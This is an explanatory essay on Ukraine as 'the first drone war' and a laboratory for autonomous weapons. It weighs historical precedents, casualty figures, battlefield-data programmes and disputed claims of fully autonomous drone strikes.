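# Ukraine as "the first drone war" and a laboratory for autonomous warfare

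## Where the phrases "first drone war" and "laboratory" came from

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by the end of the year journalists were calling the fighting the first drone war. In 2023 writers on military technology also began calling Ukraine a laboratory, where armies and companies work out how to fight with artificial intelligence and, eventually, with weapons that choose their own targets. The two phrases now often appear together. Some people use them to argue for building autonomous weapons and others to argue for banning them, so it matters what they first meant and who had reasons to repeat them.

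### Drones, jamming and autonomy

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that a person steers remotely or that follows a preset route or its own software. The word covers very different machines. *Unmanned and lethal*, a field guide published in October 2022 by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, is still a good introduction to those used early in the war. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 was a large armed aircraft with powerful cameras. Russia's Orlan-10 was a reconnaissance plane that found targets for artillery. Infantry on both sides flew small commercial quadcopters to scout ahead, correct mortar fire and sometimes drop grenades. The Russian Lancet carried a warhead and a television camera, so its operator could steer it into a gun that might have moved before artillery could fire back. The Iranian Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone with a warhead of about 30 kilograms,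 used satellite navigation to fly to power facilities far behind the front.

The FPV (first-person-view) drone became prominent later. It is small and cheap, and a pilot steers it through its camera, usually straight into the target. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) places FPV drones in a second phase of the war, after the quadcopters and Orlans of the early months, and drones controlled through fibre-optic cable in a third.

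Most drones need a radio link to a pilot, a satellite signal to navigate by, or both, and electronic warfare drowns out or fakes those signals. A jammed FPV drone loses contact with its pilot, and a Shahed that picks up false satellite signals can drift off course. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) cites estimates from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that a quadcopter lasted three flights on average and that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, with jamming one cause among several. One remedy for jamming is to send the signal through a thin cable that the drone unspools as it flies. Another is software, and AP reported in 2026 that many newer drones switch to autonomous functions when jammed and stay locked on their target.

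Terminal guidance and automatic target recognition do not by themselves make a drone an autonomous weapon. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a human has already chosen. Automatic target recognition finds and labels possible targets in the camera picture. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states have agreed no legal definition. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A drone can fly without a pilot and still not be autonomous in this sense, as when a Shahed follows a preset route to coordinates that somebody picked. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found real progress in partial autonomy but called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, with human oversight still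 critical when a drone attacks.

### "The first drone war"

Robert Farley, who teaches security and diplomacy at the University of Kentucky, used a version of the phrase before the invasion but treated it as an open question. His 19FortyFive article *Russia vs. Ukraine* was subtitled "The First Real Drone War?" He thought drones would probably play a critically important role if Russia attacked. But he noted that they had perhaps already played a decisive tactical role in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used them to tear apart Armenian positions, and he warned that people can "wildly overestimate" their impact.

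Eight months into the invasion, Meduza's editors wrote in their field guide that the conflict had become "a full-fledged drone war", but they did not call it the first. Many experts had expected a drone war, they wrote, though few had predicted which drones would prove effective. The Bayraktar, which had stood out in Nagorno-Karabakh, was an unreliable striking weapon against Russian air defences, and Ukraine had lost at least 15 of them. Meanwhile, neither army could manage without small quadcopters any longer.

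On 2 December 2022, the Washington Post called the war in Ukraine the first full-scale drone war on its front page. Khurshudyan, Ilyushina and Khudov (2022), in *Russia and Ukraine are fighting the first full-scale drone war*, based the label on a comparison with past conflicts, in which one side had typically flown drones through airspace that the other could hardly contest, as the United States did in Afghanistan and the Middle East. In Ukraine, both sides had extensive drone fleets, used them in every phase of the fighting, and had air defences and jammers to use against the other's drones.

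Their best example is the Ukrainian offensive near Kharkiv in September 2022. Days before it began, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone flew through a gap between two jamming systems near the border and found a base for Russian drones. An attack drone followed the same route and hit the base. Other drones marked command posts, artillery and ammunition depots, then flew again to correct the rocket fire and confirm the hits. When the troops moved, their commander watched on a live stream. A Bayraktar cost about $5 million, but the most popular drone in both armies was the Chinese-made Mavic, which anyone could buy online for less than $4,000. The reporters thought cheap commercial drones like this made the war unique.

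The original claim therefore depends heavily on the word "full-scale". Khurshudyan and colleagues credit the Bayraktar with a decisive role in Azerbaijan's 2020 victory, so they cannot have meant that drones had never decided a war before. They were also describing an earlier stage of the war in Ukraine. They mention neither FPV drones nor AI, and they quote a Ukrainian production goal of 2,000 small combat drones a month. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy think tank at the London School of Economics, expects Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026.

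Other writers repeated the phrase without the conditions. The next day, Semyzhenko relayed it to readers of the Ukrainian site Babel in *The first large-scale drone war*. Giles (2023) objected in January that the label "may be a little misleading", since every use of drones in Ukraine had a precedent, but people kept using it. In December 2025, Kirichenko (2025) wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the invasion "is widely recognised as the world's first drone war", but named nobody who recognises it as such. His article, *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*, omits "full-scale" from the phrase and concedes in the same sentence that drones have featured in a range of conflicts since the turn of the millennium.

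### "Laboratory"

The Post's headline is also quoted near the start of *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare* (2023), a commentary by Robin Fontes, a retired US Army major general, and Jorrit Kamminga, a researcher on defence AI. They cautioned that a drone war is "not immediately an AI war". They noted the growing talk that the conflict was hastening fully autonomous drones, but when they asked whether AI was already changing the character of warfare, they answered "Not yet". They used "laboratory" for the stage before that, in which engineers in Ukraine were tuning and adapting AI-enabled systems for immediate use on an unprecedented scale. This work, they wrote, would pave the way for future AI warfare.

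A year later, much of that caution had gone. In February 2024, GZERO Media's *Ukraine's AI battlefield* reported that Ukraine "has been described as" a living lab for AI warfare, without attributing the description. The same month, TIME published Bergengruen's (2024) *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* under a cover that read "The First AI War", roughly the claim Fontes and Kamminga had rejected. The article also quotes Kamminga calling Ukraine "a living laboratory", so two of the best-known uses of the metaphor come partly from him.

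Bergengruen was more careful than the cover. She reported that the war had settled into a stalemate of artillery and tanks, and quoted Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, as saying, "The tech bros aren't helping us too much." Most of the AI she saw was software used outside weapons, and an "AI war lab" of this kind can exist without any weapon that picks its own target. Software from the American data company Palantir sifted satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground, and offered commanders options for targets. Officials had used Clearview AI's face-matching software to identify more than 230,000 Russians.

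Bergengruen's reporting is most useful for showing who promoted the label. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, and his deputies had been marketing Ukraine's battlefields as laboratories from European capitals to Silicon Valley. "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab," he told her. The companies had their own reasons to agree. Palantir gave Ukraine its software for free, and in return it got a chance to repair its reputation and, by its own account, models that improved with each strike. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said the software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", a claim that only Palantir and the Ukrainian army could check. An investor told Bergengruen that at a recent European defence conference nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. *Ukraine's battle-tested tech*, from the Canadian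 disarmament group Project Ploughshares, made the same observation as a criticism, saying that companies saw a lucrative chance to sell their products as "battle-tested".

### How the label became policy

On 17 July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's incubator for military technology, turned the pitch into a programme called "Test in Ukraine". *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (Desmarais, 2025) sets out the terms. Allies hand over prototypes of drones, jammers or AI products, and Ukrainian forces try them at the front. Brave1 then sends back a detailed report with suggested changes and matches the maker with a Ukrainian manufacturer for joint production. Foreign staff need not go near the fighting, because the company ships its product and gives some training online, according to Reuters' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025).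 The company finds out what works, and Ukraine gets an early look at foreign technology and perhaps a production partner.

Fedorov advertised this as experience that "simply cannot be simulated in a lab". That conflicts with calling Ukraine a laboratory, but his point is fair, because a front line is valuable to manufacturers precisely because its conditions are not controlled.

In January 2026 the government also began to offer data. Target-recognition software learns from large numbers of labelled pictures, and four years of drone flights had given Ukraine an enormous stock of them. *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (Hubina, 2026) reported the launch of the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform running on Palantir software where developers train and test AI models. The digital ministry said the aim was to develop systems that detect and intercept Russian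 assets "without human intervention".

In a sense this is the autonomous weapon described in headlines, but the first targets were other drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment* lists visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds, for training interceptor drones. Only Ukrainian developers who pass a security check can use the data. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

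On 12 March, Ukraine gave foreign partners their own means of access to its battlefield data. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) describes the country as moving from "passive subject of research" to owner of the platform. Allies could train their models on real combat footage, and Ukraine expected faster progress on its own autonomous systems. It was not clear what, if anything, Ukraine would charge.

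Reports differ on how much access partners had to Ukraine's battlefield data. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, told viewers of the German broadcaster DW that partners had "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage. But the ministry wrote in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that partners train models on millions of annotated frames without direct access to sensitive databases. The two million hours may belong to a different collection. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, gives the same figure, with the same conversion to 228 years, for the archive of OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews.

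On 24 August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform that holds about 5 million images and video frames, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. In the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, ministers promised the help of British universities, researchers and companies in return. The first product due from the deal turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that protects a British defence site from protesters and spies. A month after Britain joined, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence firms could train models on the platform without taking the data away.

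Private companies trade in the same material. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling firm in Virginia, began offering more than half a million hours of drone footage from the war, labelled and ready for training AI. In DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026), its chief executive, Peter Kant, listed uses from intelligence gathering and combat operations to supply runs and commercial deliveries, and said the footage was available immediately to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. He did not disclose where the footage came from, so it is unknown what Ukraine received for it, if anything. Six days later, the headline of Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) described the footage as training AI for "autonomous targeting drone swarms", although DefenseScoop's report does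 not mention swarms.

### Three claims in one

The newest and even grander label comes from *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, in the trade publication Defense One. Tucker (2026) argued there that the story of the war had changed that spring and summer, as Ukraine combined air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to retake territory while risking fewer people. "Won" was premature because the two countries were still fighting. Seven months earlier, Kirichenko's article had run under a headline that Russia was winning the drone war.

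Calling the war in Ukraine "the first drone war" and a laboratory for autonomous warfare combines three claims. The first is historical, that no earlier war was a drone war in the relevant sense. Testing it means examining earlier wars and deciding what counts as "full-scale". The second is causal, that drones decide the fighting. Production figures cannot establish this, and neither can casualty figures alone, because a weapon can do most of the killing in a war that stays deadlocked. The third is a forecast, that the war previews weapons that choose their own targets. Whether it does depends on how much the software in these drones does without a person. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Nagorno-Karabakh could have been the first drone war, and Ukraine could still be the place where autonomous weapons begin. Drones could also decide this war with a human pilot controlling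 every one of them.

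## Earlier drone wars and how much drones decide in Ukraine

"The first drone war" could mean the first war in which anyone used drones, in which drones carried weapons, in which both sides had them, or in which they flew in defended airspace. It could also mean the first in which two armies used drones in huge numbers, for almost everything, over several years. Most of these firsts happened long before 2022.

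### Which war was first

Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026), in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, trace attacks by uncrewed aircraft back to 1849, when Austrian forces besieging Venice sent balloons loaded with explosives over the city. Drones in the modern sense became routine during the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1975, American Lightning Bugs, jet-powered drones launched from larger aircraft, made more than 3,400 flights over Southeast Asia, mostly to take photographs. More than 500 did not return. They flew over some of the best-defended territory in the world, decades before drones faced air defenses in Ukraine.

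On 9 June 1982, Israel used drones in an attack on Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Some looked like attacking jets on Syrian radar, prompting missile crews to switch on their equipment and reveal their positions. Other drones sent back live video, but crewed aircraft destroyed most of the targets.

Armed drones predate the war in Ukraine. In 1944 US Navy crews in the South Pacific steered explosive-laden TDR-1 aircraft into Japanese targets by watching a television picture from the nose, as FPV pilots do now. In the 1980s Iran armed its small Mohajer reconnaissance drone with rocket-propelled grenades to use against Iraqi troops. Both drones were marginal to their wars. After 2001 the United States made armed drones a regular weapon, against enemies that had nothing comparable. It carried out nearly 4,000 Predator and Reaper strikes in seven countries over two decades, according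 to Hoffman and colleagues.

The cheap drones used in Ukraine also have precedents. Meduza points out that Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from drones in the mid-2010s and flew homemade FPV drones at American forces in Iraq and Syria. In the Donbas, Ukrainian soldiers and Moscow-backed militias scouted with Chinese quadcopters years before the full-scale invasion.

The war in Libya is the strongest case against calling Ukraine the first drone war. In April 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. The United Arab Emirates backed Haftar with Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones, and Turkey backed the government with Bayraktars. Both types of drone carried missiles, and both sides also received air defences from abroad. In November 2019 the UN envoy, Ghassan Salamé, told the Security Council that drones had carried out more than 800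 strikes in support of Haftar and around 240 for the government. Turkish drones helped break the siege by June 2020. The disputed UN report of an autonomous attack by Kargu-2 drones also concerns this war.

In Libya, both sides had therefore already used armed drones in contested airspace for more than a year. But Libya's drone war lacked the scale and depth of Ukraine's. There were never many large drones, and foreign sponsors supplied and largely operated them. Salamé's figures add up to about 1,040 strikes in seven months. According to *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026), Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, counted more than 800,000 Russian targets hit by drones in less than six months of 2026. His total includes supply vehicles and other drones, and he has a strong incentive to make it large. Even if the true number is several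 times lower, it far exceeds Libya's.

The argument that drones won the war is stronger for Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020 than for Libya. In 44 days, Azerbaijan used bomb-dropping and one-way attack drones to destroy very large numbers of Armenian tanks, guns and air-defence systems. But Hoffman and colleagues note that the drone war was one-sided, because Armenia's drones could only scout.

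Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the British think tank Chatham House, cited precedents like these, some more than a decade old, when he raised his objection on CNN. One was the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan in April 2016, which had shown the value of one-way attack drones. He did not think Ukraine was the first war in which armies had thoroughly integrated drones into their operations, but he accepted that it was the first long, sustained conflict in which every available use of drones was indispensable to both sides.

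In Giles's definition, "long" rules out Nagorno-Karabakh, "both sides" rules out the American campaigns, and "indispensable" rules out Libya. The definition slightly overstated the role of drones when he wrote it, eleven months into the invasion. Novaya Gazeta Europe, the exiled Russian newspaper, recalled in 2025 that the first years had looked more like the world wars, with armoured columns, artillery barrages and trenches, and that drones saturated the front only gradually. Giles's sense of "first" still holds, and it now fits the war better than it did then.

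### Counting the casualties

People who argue that drones decide the war usually start with the share of casualties drones cause. Artillery caused about 80% of casualties early in the war, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*. By March 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chairs the Ukrainian parliament's defence and intelligence committee, attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. Commanders said the share reached 80% in some battles. Both estimates come from a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. In June 2026 Fedorov put drones' share of Russian losses above 90%.

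The 2026 figures come from a scheme called ePoints. Ukrainian units film their hits, officials verify the videos, and the units exchange the resulting points for more drones and other equipment. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses* lists 33,988 Russians killed or seriously wounded by drones in March 2026, 96% of the count, and 1,363 by artillery.

But Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Russia Hits Grim High in March 2026, Losing 35,351 Troops*, gives a total that is the sum of those two numbers, which, taken literally, would mean that Russia lost no soldiers to mines, rifles or missiles that month. Those losses are presumably missing because drones film their own attacks and mines do not. Kabachynskyi concedes that real losses were higher because Ukraine could not identify every artillery strike or verify every casualty from small arms.

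The 96% figure is probably too high, but drones very likely cause most Russian casualties. For the drones' true share to be 80%, other weapons would have had to cause about 7,000 unrecorded casualties in March, which seems possible. For the share to be only half, they would have had to cause more than 32,000, nearly doubling Russia's losses for the month.

Ukrainian doctors and officers offer a partial check, since they earn no points for their own side's wounded. On ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast in 2026, the military analyst Rob Lee cited the head surgeon of the corps holding the Pokrovsk area, who estimated that only about 2% of his casualties came from small arms, but this does not separate drones from shells. Lee also asked two brigade commanders about the drones' share, and both said 100%. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relayed a figure of 70% from an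 unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk in 2025, but this was for injuries from FPV drones along the roads and included civilians.

### What a share leaves out

Drones' share of casualties can rise without drones becoming any deadlier. Suppose drones cause 60 casualties in a week and artillery causes 40. If the artillery then runs short of shells and causes only 15, the drones' share rises from 60% to 80%, even though they still cause 60. Something like this happened in Ukraine, though drones also became far more numerous. Both armies were short of shells by 2023, according to Meduza, and turned to drones partly for that reason.

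The larger problem is that weapons work together. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, accepts in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025) that drones had become the main source of Russian losses. But minefields were restricting where the Russians could go, and artillery, missiles and glide bombs were forcing them to spread out. Without those threats, he argues, Russia would find it much easier to protect itself from drones. If a minefield keeps a soldier in the open and a drone kills him, his death is counted only as a drone kill. Artillery can also deter soldiers from advancing, which casualty tables don't show. Kostenko himself, quoted in The Odessa Journal, said that with a 152mm shell coming at you, "you really start to reconsider whether it's worth going any further."

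Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served for six months with Ukrainian forces in the Donbas, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that 43% of his FPV team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, and in about 10% the drone reached its target but the warhead failed.

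The team's targets are more damaging to the drones' reputation. The vast majority of sorties were against targets that a mortar, or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit. Fewer than 10% of missions did something that nothing else could have done. Jajcay accepts that drones cause 60 to 70% of casualties, but his experience suggests that many FPV drones finish off targets that another weapon hit first, and that the figure also includes casualties from the bomber drones that often struck before them.

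Jajcay's cost argument is weaker. An FPV sortie used about $500 of equipment, while a mortar shell cost less than $100. But at a 43% hit rate, each FPV hit cost about $1,200, so mortars were cheaper per hit only if at least one in about twelve shells hit its target. Jajcay gives no figure for how often they did. Meduza describes Ukrainian fields in 2022 covered with craters from thousands of shells, most of which had done the enemy no harm.

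An expert interviewed for the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* responds directly to Jajcay, granting that some of his points are valid but saying he drew "totally wrong conclusions" from individual experience. The expert argues that drone teams do badly when they work outside a unit's normal system for finding targets and directing fire, and that they then blame the drones. This could well explain why Jajcay's commanders kept sending him to targets that were already hit, but it does not explain the jamming or the dud warheads. Jajcay's hit rate comes from one team's records and cannot represent all of the army's drone crews, but the expert gives no alternative figure.

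### Evolution or revolution

Jajcay joined an argument that began before the invasion. In *International Security* in 2022, Antonio Calcara and co-authors argued that drones had not revolutionised war. They examined Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that drones did well where the defenders had poor or badly run air defences. Competent defences can find and shoot down drones as they can other aircraft.

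Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military affairs, argued more broadly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that results depended on how armies used their troops. Weapons could not explain why Ukraine broke through quickly near Kharkiv while other offensives failed, because the same weapons were present in both cases. Soldiers who disperse, take cover and combine infantry with supporting fire can survive very lethal weapons, as they have since 1918, and an attacker can still break through a shallow defence with few reserves behind it.

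In *Evolution Not Revolution*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn (2024) found that drones had transformed the battlefield but had given neither army a decisive edge. Small drones carried small warheads, most still needed a pilot, and each side soon copied the other's inventions. Their most important job was finding targets, mainly for artillery, and "mass artillery fires still dominate battlefield outcomes." An FPV drone could reach roughly six times as far as the most advanced anti-tank weapon, but it disabled vehicles more often than it destroyed them. Pettyjohn left open the possibility that more autonomous and better connected drones would bring a revolution later.

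Hoffman and colleagues think drones have revolutionised warfare. They distinguish a revolution in military affairs, which changes armies, from the much rarer military revolution, which also reshapes states and societies. The historians they cite count only five military revolutions since 1648, including the French Revolution's mass conscription and the arrival of nuclear weapons. Hoffman and colleagues apply four criteria from the Pentagon analyst Andrew Krepinevich: new technology, its integration into larger systems, new ways of fighting and new organisations. Their evidence comes from published work and ten expert interviews.

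The war in Ukraine meets all four criteria fairly easily. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones in June 2024, and Russia did the same in November 2025. But the criteria mostly describe changes inside armed forces. Meeting them is good evidence of a revolution in military affairs, but it does little to show that drones belong on a list with the French Revolution. It also doesn't show that drones determine who wins, which is what "drones decide the war" would ordinarily mean.

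### The kill zone

The front has changed since Biddle and Pettyjohn wrote. Soldiers now call the drone-covered land along it the kill zone. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band roughly 10 to 20 miles wide on each side of a line more than 700 miles long. In many places Ukraine holds that line with fewer than ten soldiers per mile, who hide underground and report Russian movements to drone crews further back. An officer told NPR that one group took four hours to walk a kilometre because it had to take cover each time a drone came over. Moving at night is even more dangerous because thermal cameras detect body heat.

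The effects of drones that Lee describes in the podcast go well beyond better artillery spotting. Infantry commonly stay in a hole or a cellar for three to six months, and heavy drones drop almost all their food, water and ammunition. Commanders often tell them not to shoot at Russians unless they come within 20 or 30 metres, because firing reveals the position to the drone overhead, and the other side can usually destroy a position it has found. Vehicles can hardly approach.

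Drones also reach the roads behind the troops. In the summer of 2025, Ukrainian soldiers reported losing two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk and having to carry supplies in on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War. By 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russian supply vehicles at longer range. Lee describes drones costing less than $5,000 that hit trucks 50 to 100 kilometres behind the line, and says Russia has begun moving its fuel stores further back.

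Some of the sceptics' claims are out of date. Artillery no longer dominates the fighting as Pettyjohn described in early 2024, and it is hard to argue that drones matter mainly for reconnaissance when they do most of the killing. Calcara and co-authors were right that air defences can counter large drones such as the Bayraktar, but air defences have not neutralised small ones. RUSI says that usually only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, and the army can accept this because the drones are cheap. Parts of Jajcay's article already look dated, though it is less than two years old. He could not remember a single target beyond mortar range, which is unusual now that the kill zone is so deep. He also never flew fibre-optic drones, which are immune to the jamming that stopped nearly a third of his sorties.

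Biddle's argument is harder to judge. Ukrainian armoured columns broke into Russia's lightly defended Kursk region in August 2024, as he would have predicted. Infantry in 2026 also take his advice to disperse and hide to an extreme. But he expected dispersion and cover to let a skilled army keep manoeuvring, and neither army has managed that on the main front, where any concentration of troops now draws drones within minutes or hours.

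The sceptics' central claim, that drones would not decide who wins, has held up much better. The front has barely moved in four years, and drones have helped to hold it in place. Pettyjohn's explanation still fits, since Ukraine made FPV drones a mass weapon and Russia copied them, then Russia introduced fibre-optic drones and Ukraine copied those. Bronk observed in 2025 that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in drones. Ukraine's position has since improved, which Lee credits largely to better drones, while an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gives more credit to how Ukraine now combines drones with infantry and artillery.

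Drones are also covering for a shortage of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, found sectors where at most twelve soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, with drones, ground robots, sensors, mines and drone-guided artillery in place of the rest. Taking territory, however, still requires soldiers to walk there and stay, and Lee has yet to meet a brigade that thinks it has enough infantry.

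## How autonomous the drones in Ukraine are

Ukraine wants machines that need less human attention mainly because it is short of soldiers. Officers and manufacturers told CSIS that they hoped to take people out of direct combat as far as possible. The Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", so a system it calls autonomous may still be controlled by a person. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines by remote control.

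### One attack, step by step

A drone's autonomy is easier to judge by asking whether a person or software does each of the four steps in an attack: flying the drone to the area, finding a target, choosing to attack it, and steering the drone into it.

| Drone | Fly to the area | Find a target | Choose it | Steer into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone flown by hand | Pilot | Pilot or scout drone's crew | Pilot or commander | Pilot |
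| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot, sometimes software | Pilot, sometimes with software | Pilot or commander | Software |
| Shahed on a preset route | Software | People, before launch | People, before launch | Software |
| Autonomous weapon | Usually software | Software | Software | Software |

When a crew sends an FPV drone with terminal guidance after a truck, software keeps the drone stable on the way and may fly the whole route. Near the front, automatic target recognition marks objects in the picture that look like vehicles or people. CSIS found that the range of this software had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. It can recognise some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but Russian forces keep changing how they hide, so developers constantly need new footage.

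The pilot decides whether an object is a Russian truck worth attacking with a drone and, if so, locks on to it. The software then follows the truck and steers the drone into it, even if the truck moves or the pilot loses the video feed. In 2025, CSIS found that the systems in use did not typically find, select and engage targets on their own.

The third step poses little technical difficulty. A drone that can recognise a truck and steer into it already has most of what it needs to attack trucks without human approval. Smith makes a similar point in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* about systems examined in March 2026, which could navigate, continue under jamming and complete a strike but still required a human to choose the target. The pilot adds mostly judgement, such as noticing that the truck is Ukrainian or that the soldier next to it has his hands up.

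### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot's signal weakens as the drone flies away, and hills and buildings can block it when the drone descends. The signal from a jammer near the target gets stronger as the drone approaches. The link therefore tends to fail in the last stretch, when a pilot steering by hand needs it most. Software on the drone can finish the attack without the link.

The risk of losing the link is a good reason to automate a drone's steering, but it doesn't mean software must choose the target. If a pilot can lock on from a kilometre away, they may be able to choose the target before the link fails. Better recognition software can therefore make it easier to leave that choice to a person.

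The drawback is that more time passes between the pilot's decision and the strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a civilian could walk up to the truck in that time. CSIS says operators can override the autonomous functions, but they need a working link to do so, and the jammer may have cut it.

The pressure to automate target selection is greatest when a crew cannot see the target before losing contact with the drone. A preset route is enough to reach a fixed target such as a power station, but if the targets are trucks moving far behind the front, a person or the drone's software has to find them when the drone arrives.

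### What guidance adds

*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a 2024 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, found that the use of AI in the war was experimental and mostly supportive. AI helped people analyse drone footage, combine reports and assess damage, but the military had not yet used it in fully autonomous modes on the battlefield. Bondar, who used to work in Ukraine's defence ministry, told GZERO Media that when she discussed the technology with people at the front, they replied that "we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars".

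Her second study, published in March 2025, reported that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, 100 hits would take about 133 drones instead of about 667. If these figures are right, this partial autonomy lowers the cost of a hit as long as it makes each drone less than five times as expensive.

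The study's claim that strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits only the low end of the improvement its own ranges allow. A rise from 20% to 70–80% is an increase of 3.5 to 4 times, but a rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold, and a rise from 10% to 70–80% is seven- to eightfold. The study also says that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine, which implies a starting success rate of about 11–13% if one hit is enough.

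The bigger uncertainty is whether the starting rate was typical. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, although the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. Jajcay's team, at 43%, was within the range for most units. A rise from 30–50% to 80% would multiply the hit rate by only 1.6 to 2.7. The CSIS figures may describe inexperienced pilots or heavily jammed sectors. Bondar also relied partly on interviews with manufacturers, who have an interest in making the improvement look large.

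In either case, the gains come from software guiding the drone to its target better than a pilot with a bad signal can. A person still chooses the target, so the success rates don't show that software chooses targets well. These drones were also uncommon at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

Officials had expected faster progress. In January 2023 AP reported that Fedorov saw great potential for fully autonomous killer drones within the next six months. His forecast is hard to call false because he did not promise a working weapon by July. But more than two years later Bondar found that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the technology was not good enough.

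### The "Terminator" test

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched into an AI-controlled "Terminator" mode and looked for targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, and the drones had no connection to anyone after the switch.

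Humans had chosen the area, and the drones were to attack whatever they found there. If that is what happened, the drones were autonomous weapons by any common definition.

But no video shows the attack. Piloted drones flew over the area later, and their crews reported "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) says the conclusion that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers rests on this later flight. That is weak evidence, because shells and piloted drones were also killing people in that part of the front. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed his story. It adds that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators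 to check.

The results were also unimpressive. Ten drones scored about three hits if each soldier and the truck are counted separately, though some drones may have found nothing to attack. This hardly supports Kokhanovskyy's claim that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". One academic who spoke to New Scientist thought the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop worked better. If so, it would make sense to stop after one attempt. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems.

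It is unclear which rule the test would have broken. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but taken literally, this would forbid the terminal guidance Ukraine buys. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, and reports that officials and defence companies were discussing how to relax it.

These doubts quickly disappeared as the story spread. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat, although nobody had confirmed it.

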